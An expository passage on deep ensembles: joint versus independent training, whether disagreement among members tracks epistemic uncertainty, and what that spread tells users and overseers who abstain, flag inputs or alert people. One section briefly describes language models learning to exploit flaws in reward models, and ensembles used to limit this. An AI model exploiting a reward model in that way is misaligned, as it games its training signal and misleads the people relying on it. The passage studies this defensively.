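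A connected network succeeds if every theory has at least one such supporter. The supporter of the best theory never stops returning to it, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. That supporter's neighbours gradually learn from the results, then their neighbours do, until the whole network favours a best theory.

The analogy with joint training has limits. In the successful group, every scientist's chance of choosing a best theory approaches 1, so the group corrects its members' faults, whereas joint training can leave the members' errors in place and make only their average right. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also state their results in terms of what scientists do, not what they believe. They point out that a scientist who tests every theory in rotation forever would learn which is best without ever acting on it.

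Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that methods that succeed regardless of what their neighbours do always form successful groups. By contrast, a linear pool of calibrated members is always miscalibrated when the members disagree.

In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) are sceptical of real-world examples of rational groups with irrational members. They discuss information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence, and argue that these can be a form of cooperation. Exaggerated reports are similar, because they look irrational as individual forecasts but are the best reports for improving the pool. Free offsets do not fit this explanation, since they do not help the pool.

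### The view that only the pool believes

Alternatively, the ensemble might have a belief that its members do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes Margaret Gilbert's 1989 argument for "plural subjects" as one possible foundation for a theory of knowledge in groups. Gilbert was writing about human groups, whose members can make joint commitments, but the idea that a whole can have a belief its parts lack does not depend on such commitments.

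The view is most convincing for jointly trained members with a shared input. They are trained as one network, and only their pooled forecast has a proper incentive. The division into members may then matter no more than the division into layers, and there is little reason to look for a separate belief in each layer.

The view is incomplete when members receive private signals. A model that receives only X-rays may have information that its partners lack, and a fixed translation may recover a useful forecast from its output alone. This distinguishes the model from an arbitrary part of a network, though it does not prove that the model has a belief.

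In a weather ensemble, any belief about rain would be better attributed to the network's whole distribution than to a single member or a particular pool of 50 samples. If one pool gives a 30% chance of rain, another from the same network with the same input could easily give 24% or 36%.

Like a member, the pool has only one output. If one output is too little evidence to attribute a belief to a member, it is also too little to attribute one to the pool, unless a larger system uses the pool to guide its actions. The pool's forecasts can still be well calibrated even if it has no beliefs.

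## What the spread among members can tell a user or overseer

People who rely on an ensemble often treat the spread among its members as a measure of how little the ensemble has learned about a case. A hospital might set its software to withhold a diagnosis or pass the case to a doctor when the networks disagree. This works if members agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. There is some reason to expect that pattern when members are trained independently, but not when they are trained jointly. The difference can be shown exactly for linear predictors under squared error.

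### Linear predictors

Suppose each member multiplies an input's features by its own weights and adds up the results, so its output is *w*ⱼ·*x*. The pool is the average output. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the pooled squared error for member *j*'s weights is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\big(\bar f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Nothing in this expression depends on *j*, so every member receives the same update at every step. The difference between two members' weights therefore never changes, nor does the difference between their outputs on any input. If the starting weights are independent random numbers with variance α², the variance of the members' outputs is α²‖*x*‖² throughout training. This variance depends on the size of the input, not on whether the training data contained anything similar.

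When members train independently, the formula uses each member's own error instead of the pool's. Two members that differ on a training input then receive different updates, which bring their predictions on that input closer together. The only differences that remain after training are those that don't affect predictions on any training input. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for members with more weights than training cases and for outcomes without noise. The final variance among members on an input *x* is α²‖*x*⊥‖², where *x*⊥ is the part of *x* that no weighted sum of training inputs can reproduce.

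For example, suppose every training input has the features (1, 0) and a target of 1. Two members start with the weights (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4). The table compares their outputs on the familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

| Training | Familiar: outputs | Familiar: spread | Unfamiliar: outputs | Unfamiliar: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.16 |
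| Independent | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Joint | 1.3 and 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Joint, long training with very weak weight decay | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The spread distinguishes the two inputs after independent training, but after joint training it only reproduces the starting weights. If the members had started with (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.3), the familiar input would have had the larger spread.

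Weight decay removes the same proportion of every weight at each step, so it shrinks the members' differences on all inputs at the same rate. The jointly trained members end up agreeing on the unfamiliar input although they have learned nothing about it. Weight decay eventually does this to independently trained members too, but their differences on familiar inputs disappear much sooner because the data also reduce them. For some time, then, they disagree mainly on unfamiliar inputs, which is the useful pattern. A blend with λ below 1 leads to the same pattern as independent training, but more slowly.

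### Why deep networks can behave differently

A deep network learns its own features, so two members can respond differently to the same gradient. Suppose the first member's feature for some input is twice as large as the second's. The same gradient then moves the first member's output four times as far, because the size of the feature affects both the change in the weight and the effect of that change. If both members start at 0 and training moves their average to 1, they finish at 1.6 and 0.4. Joint training has raised their spread, measured as variance, from 0 to 0.36.

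Members with different features might also disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which would make the spread a useful warning, but the pooled loss gives no reason to expect this. Very wide networks should stay closer to the linear case, because their features hardly change during training and are nearly the same for every member.

The spread can even grow as the pool becomes more certain, so an alarm based on it would go off when the pool was most certain. Under the model dominance described earlier, three of four members might always output a log-odds of 0 while the fourth alone determines the logarithmic pool's forecast. The spread in log-odds is then three times the square of the pool's log-odds. It is about 0.5 when the pool's forecast is 60% and about 63 when the forecast is 99%.

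### Independent members that agree without knowing

Independent training does not guarantee an informative spread either. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. They often estimate epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the linear pool minus the members' average entropy. This estimate is zero when the members agree. Young proves that it can approach zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

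In Young's example, cases come in two types, and a hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. Events of the first type happen half the time whatever the switch's position. Events of the second type happen 90% of the time if the switch is on and 10% if it is off. The available data contain only the first type, and the forecast concerns the second. More data of the first type can never reveal the switch, so the epistemic uncertainty remains at 0.368 nats out of a total of 0.693. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms.)

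The theorem concerns predictors trained across many such problems, so that each learns the best forecast to make from a given dataset. It assumes that this best forecast is unique, that the members can represent it, and that training approaches it from any random start. It also requires a disagreement measure that is bounded, continuous and zero when all members agree. All members then converge to the same forecast, here 50%, and the measured disagreement goes to zero. In Young's experiment, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training.

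The forecast of 50% is correct, and the user can see from it that the outcome is uncertain. But the user can't see from the zero spread that a few observations of the second type would move the forecast close to 90% or 10%. The spread would show this only if half of the members output 0.9 and half output 0.1. A jointly trained linear pool could produce those outputs by accident, since they average 0.5. But the average is also 0.5 if every member outputs 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0 nats, or if half output 1 and half output 0, which gives 0.693 nats.

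Young's other result uses the linear members above. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with variance τ², the correct variance for an output is τ²‖*x*⊥‖², while the ensemble's variance is α²‖*x*⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)², which depends on how the engineer chose the starting weights. In tests with 60 weights, 20 training cases and 256 members, the formula for the ensemble's variance had a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble's variance matched the correct variance only where α equaled τ.

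Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. In this example, however, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the epistemic variance, so the ensemble still ranks every input correctly. Someone choosing the most uncertain cases needs only the ranking, and someone setting an alarm could fit the threshold to data. Joint training replaces ‖*x*⊥‖² with ‖*x*‖² in the ensemble's variance, so the ranking is no longer correct either.

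### How informative independent ensembles are in practice

The spread among members appears to be of little use in graph neural networks, which make predictions about structures such as roads or molecules by passing information between neighbouring points. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five independently trained networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed. In classification, the ensembles assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network did. Earlier studies of image recognition had found gains of about 20%.

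The ensembles' uncertainty estimates also did not indicate when data was unfamiliar. Under a deliberate shift in the data, errors grew but the likelihood gain stayed below 3%. On a dataset of road speeds, the ensemble had a log loss of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a forecast that ignored the input. Its estimated uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked where it had training data.

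Vieira and colleagues suggest why the members agree in their predictions about individual points. Because message passing makes neighbouring predictions similar and the members all fit the same training points, their differences are close to zero at those points and can grow only gradually in between. The members' weights still differed, since averaging them into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member.

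Jain and Bates (2025) take a more favourable view in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. To separate the variation due to the data from the variation due to random seeds, they train on many reweighted versions of the data, with several seeds for each. Most of the epistemic uncertainty they estimated in their experiments came from the seeds, and an ordinary independent ensemble captures this part.

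The reweighting method is also proven correct with enough data, provided that the model can represent the truth and the data identify its parameters. Ordinary logistic regression can meet these conditions, but every seed leads to the same single best solution if training runs to completion. That solution varies only with the data, so an ensemble of seeds shows no variation. Neural networks do vary with the seed, but many settings of their weights give the same predictions, so the proof's conditions do not hold for them. The proof therefore gives the experiments less support than it may seem to.

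Jain and Bates's formula also shows why the same spread can mean different things. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the epistemic uncertainty is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of the forecast}}{2p(1-p)}.$$

A standard deviation of 5 percentage points gives 0.005 nats when *p* is 50% and 0.026 nats when *p* is 95%. The squared spread is the same in both cases, so a fixed threshold on it can't distinguish them.

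The largest recent study finds that disagreement among language models is informative but does not reveal most of their error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models of similar size from several public families, and also trained small models of their own. They split the average member's avoidable log loss into two parts. The first part equals the spread, and pooling removes it. The second part remains after pooling and includes any error that all members share, which their disagreement cannot reveal.

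The spread and the remaining error both shrink as models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly, so its share of the avoidable loss grows. In the public families, making the models ten times larger lowers the spread by 24–37% and the remaining error by 42–53%, according to the fitted curves. If the curves hold up to a trillion parameters, the spread would account for 17–33% of the avoidable loss at that size. These figures depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, which nobody can measure directly. If text were perfectly predictable, the spread's share would fall as models grow in all four public families tested.

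They also checked whether the spread identifies which contexts models do badly in, using the forecasts of a larger or otherwise stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. For the larger public models, the spread predicted the distance from that reference better than either a single model's entropy or a probe trained on the model's internal activations. This is good evidence that the spread of separately trained models can rank contexts by how badly models do in them, though the test misses any error that the reference shares with the ensemble.

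### A larger spread from training on the pool

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested training on the pooled loss directly. They took a partly trained model and continued training two copies of it on the same remaining data in different orders. One copy trained normally. The other trained on a blend of its own loss and the loss of a logarithmic pool, with the first copy's current predictions held fixed in each update. The table gives results in bits per byte on held-out text for a model with 2.8 million parameters.

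| Second model | Mean member loss | Spread | Pool's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, λ = 0 | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Branch, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Branch, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Trained separately from the start | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At λ = 1 the spread was 2.7 times as large as at λ = 0, but the pool's loss hardly changed because the second model's own loss had risen. The separately trained model produced an even larger spread with no increase in the members' losses. The researchers repeated the comparison at three larger sizes, up to 51 million parameters. Across the four sizes, the spread at λ = 1 was 2.3 to 2.7 times as large as at λ = 0, and higher member losses offset 93–106% of the increase.

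A user who saw only the spread would think the λ = 1 pair revealed far more uncertainty than the ordinary branch. The experiment changed only one member and did not establish whether the extra disagreement fell on the harder parts of the text, so some of that disagreement may have been useful.

The table also shows that sharing early training reduces the spread. For members that trained together until halfway, the fitted curve predicts a reduction of about 63%. Low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model, cut the spread by a further factor of two to four compared with retraining the whole model from the same late checkpoint. Ensembles that save compute in these ways can therefore look more certain than separately trained ones, even without a joint loss.

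### Abstaining and flagging unfamiliar inputs

Suppose an ensemble makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and its operator withholds the 200 with the largest spread among members. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 5%. If joint training has made the spread unrelated to the errors, the 200 withheld predictions contain about 20 errors, and the rate among the rest stays at about 10%.

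After joint training, the pool's probability is a better basis than the spread for abstaining on familiar data, because the loss rewards the pool for getting that probability right. The operator can withhold forecasts near 50% and check on held-out data that the remaining probabilities match how often the events occur. On unfamiliar inputs, neither the pool's probability nor the spread was tested in training.

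When a jointly trained ensemble is used to flag unfamiliar inputs, leftover differences between its members can cause false alarms on familiar ones. Weight decay can also remove the differences everywhere, and the operator then gets no warning when the inputs change. An operator who sees a low alarm rate therefore can't tell from it whether the inputs are familiar or the members have lost their differences.

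As noted earlier, the members of a linear pool can hardly disagree when the pool is nearly certain. The average of their squared outputs cannot exceed their average output, so the spread is at most

$$\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

This limit is 0.25 when the pooled forecast is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 99%. An alarm set at 0.02 could therefore never go off for a mistake made with 99% confidence, however the members were trained.

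### Choosing data to label

Labelling is often expensive, so engineers request labels for the cases where the members disagree most. If the members are trained independently, training on a new label moves them all towards the same answer. They then disagree less on similar cases, and engineers next request labels for different ones.

A jointly trained ensemble that requests labels where the spread among its members is largest can get stuck. In the linear example, the members output 1.3 and 0.7 for the familiar input, and the pool is exactly right. A new label for that input matches the pool's output, so the gradient is zero and the spread remains 0.09. If this is the largest spread among the available cases, the system will request the same kind of label again and learn nothing from it.

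Even an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty doesn't show which data would reduce it. Young distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only a different source can remove. In the example of the hidden switch, an engineer who responded to high uncertainty by collecting more cases of the first type would spend the whole budget without reducing it. If one new case in 1,000 were of the second type, 500 new cases would have a 61% chance of containing none.

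More data can slightly increase the epistemic uncertainty of a forecast if the data don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. Young simulated a quantity that behaves the same under two hypotheses wherever there are data, but differently at the point of the forecast. Increasing the number of observations from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Young shows that an observation's value for a forecast is the information it gives about the unknown hypothesis, minus the part that would be redundant once the forecast outcome was known. Methods that look only for information about the hypothesis leave out this subtraction.

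### Alerting a person

If a system alerts a person when members' reports differ by more than a set threshold, joint training changes how often it does so. In the earlier example of two noisy measurements, honest members report *s*/2 and jointly trained members report 2*s*/3. With a threshold of 1.5, honest members trigger an alert in 3.4% of cases and jointly trained members in 11%. The signals are the same, so the additional alerts give the person no new information.

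The alarm would be useless here even if the members reported honestly. Because the amount of noise is known, the expected squared error of the best pool is 0.333 whatever the two signals are. Members with private signals often disagree only because they observed different things, and this need not make the pool less reliable. Their disagreement is a useful warning when a large difference suggests a problem, such as a failed instrument or more noise than usual.

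Consulting one jointly trained member about an alert may not provide a second opinion, because the member has only had to improve the average. If the pool's forecast is 70% and one member outputs 0.9, that output may simply offset another member's 0.5. By contrast, two doctors who examine a patient separately each try to reach the right diagnosis, so agreement between them gives some additional assurance.

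If the pool already makes the best use of all the members' inputs, a single member's output cannot improve the pooled forecast. If the pool is wrong, the member's output might help, but joint training gives no reason to trust it more than the pool. Independently trained members are better candidates for a second opinion, since each has learned to output its own probability. But they usually share their training data and design, so they can make the same mistake. Five matching answers from them are therefore much weaker evidence than five separate investigations.

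### Agreement at no cost

An overseer who treats disagreement among members as a problem might ask for a training penalty on it. If all members have the same input and enough capacity, each can learn to output what the pool already outputs. The spread then falls to zero, but the pool's forecasts and loss stay the same, and every member now shares the pool's mistakes.

The effect on warnings depends on where the engineer applies the penalty. In the linear example, a penalty on the familiar input makes both members output 1 there and leaves them at 0.4 and −0.4 on the unfamiliar one. Independent training produces the same useful pattern. But if the engineer also applies the penalty to unlabelled inputs from the new setting, the members learn to agree there too, and the warning disappears. The pooled training loss is zero in both cases.

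When members have private signals, making them agree reduces the pool's accuracy. The two members with noisy measurements could agree in every case only by ignoring their signals and always reporting 0, which would raise the pool's error from 0.333 to 1. An overseer who rewards agreement in such an ensemble therefore gives its members an incentive to discard information.

### Shared targets, reward models and teams

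Reinforcement learning offers an older example of the harm from linking ensemble members. The networks estimate how much future reward an action will bring, and their training targets include estimates for later steps. To avoid overrating unfamiliar actions, many methods used the lowest estimate in the ensemble as the target for every member. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this shared pessimistic target can in effect make the estimates too optimistic.

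They instead gave each network a target based on its own estimates and combined the networks only when choosing actions. On difficult navigation tasks, this did much better than earlier methods. Ensembles that saved computation by sharing parts of a network among members did not match it. The comparison with joint training is only an analogy, since each network with a shared target still had its own error. But the results show that linking members during training can undermine a safety margin based on their disagreement.

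Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, raise a similar problem. A language model may learn answers that exploit a flaw in one reward model, so engineers sometimes combine several. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the later finding that language models with a shared early history disagree less. Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not stop the exploitation entirely, because their members shared some flaws.

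A team reward, like a pooled loss, can leave individual answers unchecked. Suppose three language models vote on an answer, and each receives a reward if the majority is right. On a question where two of them reliably give the right answer, the third model's vote never affects the reward, so on average training does not push it towards any answer. An overseer who later reads its dissent on such a question as a warning is relying on a vote that the reward did not shape. This reasoning does not apply directly if a single shared model casts all three votes, because an update for one vote changes the others too.

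### Checking an ensemble before relying on its spread

An overseer needs cases with known outcomes that were held out of training to tell whether the spread among members is useful. Alamri and colleagues note that disagreement can be calculated without labels, but measuring how far the forecasts are from the truth requires them.

The simplest check is to score each member separately on these cases. If a member's log loss is much higher than the pool's, the overseer should first fit a temperature to its forecasts, to separate overconfidence that can be corrected from missing information. A member that still scores no better than a constant forecast of the base rate after this correction should not be used as a second opinion.

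A second check is whether the pool does worse on held-out cases where the spread is larger. In a linear pool, both the spread and the error tend to be larger when the forecast is near 50%, so an overall correlation may only repeat what the forecast already shows. Comparing cases with similar forecasts, such as those between 80% and 90%, is more informative. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, the overseer needs about 680 cases in each of the low-spread and high-spread groups.

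A test of whether the spread flags unfamiliar inputs has to include held-out cases that are unfamiliar, such as records from a hospital that supplied no training data. Checking the pool's calibration can't replace this test because, as Young points out, a predictor can pass every calibration test even when a different source of data could remove much of its uncertainty. The 50% forecast in the hidden-switch example, for instance, is perfectly calibrated.

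Vieira and colleagues used another check that needs no retraining. In their regression ensembles, each member forecasts both a value and a variance. They kept the average value but computed the uncertainty from the average variance alone, ignoring how much the members' values disagreed. On two of the three datasets, this barely changed the log loss, so the disagreement had contributed almost nothing.

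The most direct test of joint training is to train a comparison ensemble with the same design and data but a separate loss for each member. If the independent ensemble's spread predicts errors on the held-out cases and the jointly trained one's does not, the training objective is the likely reason. A second jointly trained ensemble with new starting weights is also useful. If its forecasts match the first one's but its members disagree on different cases, the spread mostly reflects the starting weights. Either comparison roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Branching from a shared checkpoint takes less compute, but it reduces the spread that the comparison is meant to measure.

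### Repairs and their costs

If the spread fails these checks, the engineer can retrain with a λ below 1. This can make a pool of small members less accurate, and most of the exaggeration caused by private signals remains. Members meant to serve as random samples need a loss such as the fair CRPS.

Anchoring changes weight decay so that it pulls each member towards its own starting weights instead of zero. For independently trained linear members, this preserves their differences on unfamiliar inputs. Young notes earlier work showing that such an ensemble can sample the correct range of possible models if the starting weights also come from the right distribution. The engineer therefore has to know, before seeing the data, how large the weights should be. Anchoring would not repair a jointly trained linear ensemble, because it would also preserve the members' arbitrary differences on familiar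 inputs.

Other methods adjust the outputs after training. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, correct the members' confidence and their disagreement separately. If *z*ⱼ is a member's logit and *z̄* the members' average, the adjusted logit is

$$\frac{\bar z+c_2(z_j-\bar z)}{c_1}.$$

The method uses the two constants that give the best log loss on held-out data, then averages the resulting probabilities. A *c*₂ above 1 enlarges the disagreement between members. For example, logits of 3 and 1 produce a forecast of 84% without adjustment and 74% when *c*₂ is 2, while logits of 2 and 2 produce 88% in both cases. The adjustment lowers confidence mainly where members disagree, which a single temperature cannot do.

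Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers and report log losses up to 15% lower than with other calibration methods. In some cases, five adjusted members did better than 50 members with ordinary temperature scaling. The adjustment takes little computation, but they designed it for independently trained members, and it rescales all differences alike. If a jointly trained ensemble's differences are arbitrary, the best *c*₂ should be close to zero, which nearly removes them from the forecast. The fitted constant is therefore another sign of whether the disagreement is informative, at least for cases like those in the held-out data.

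An operator who needs the accuracy of a jointly trained pool can keep it for forecasts and train a second ensemble, with independently trained members, for warnings. This leaves the forecasts unchanged but requires computing power to train and run both ensembles. The second ensemble also has to pass the same checks, since independent training was not enough for the graph networks. On the road data, a Bayesian version of the network, which learns a distribution over its weights, had a log loss of 1.32, against 2.39 for the independent ensemble. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby points have similar values, did better still, at 0.98.
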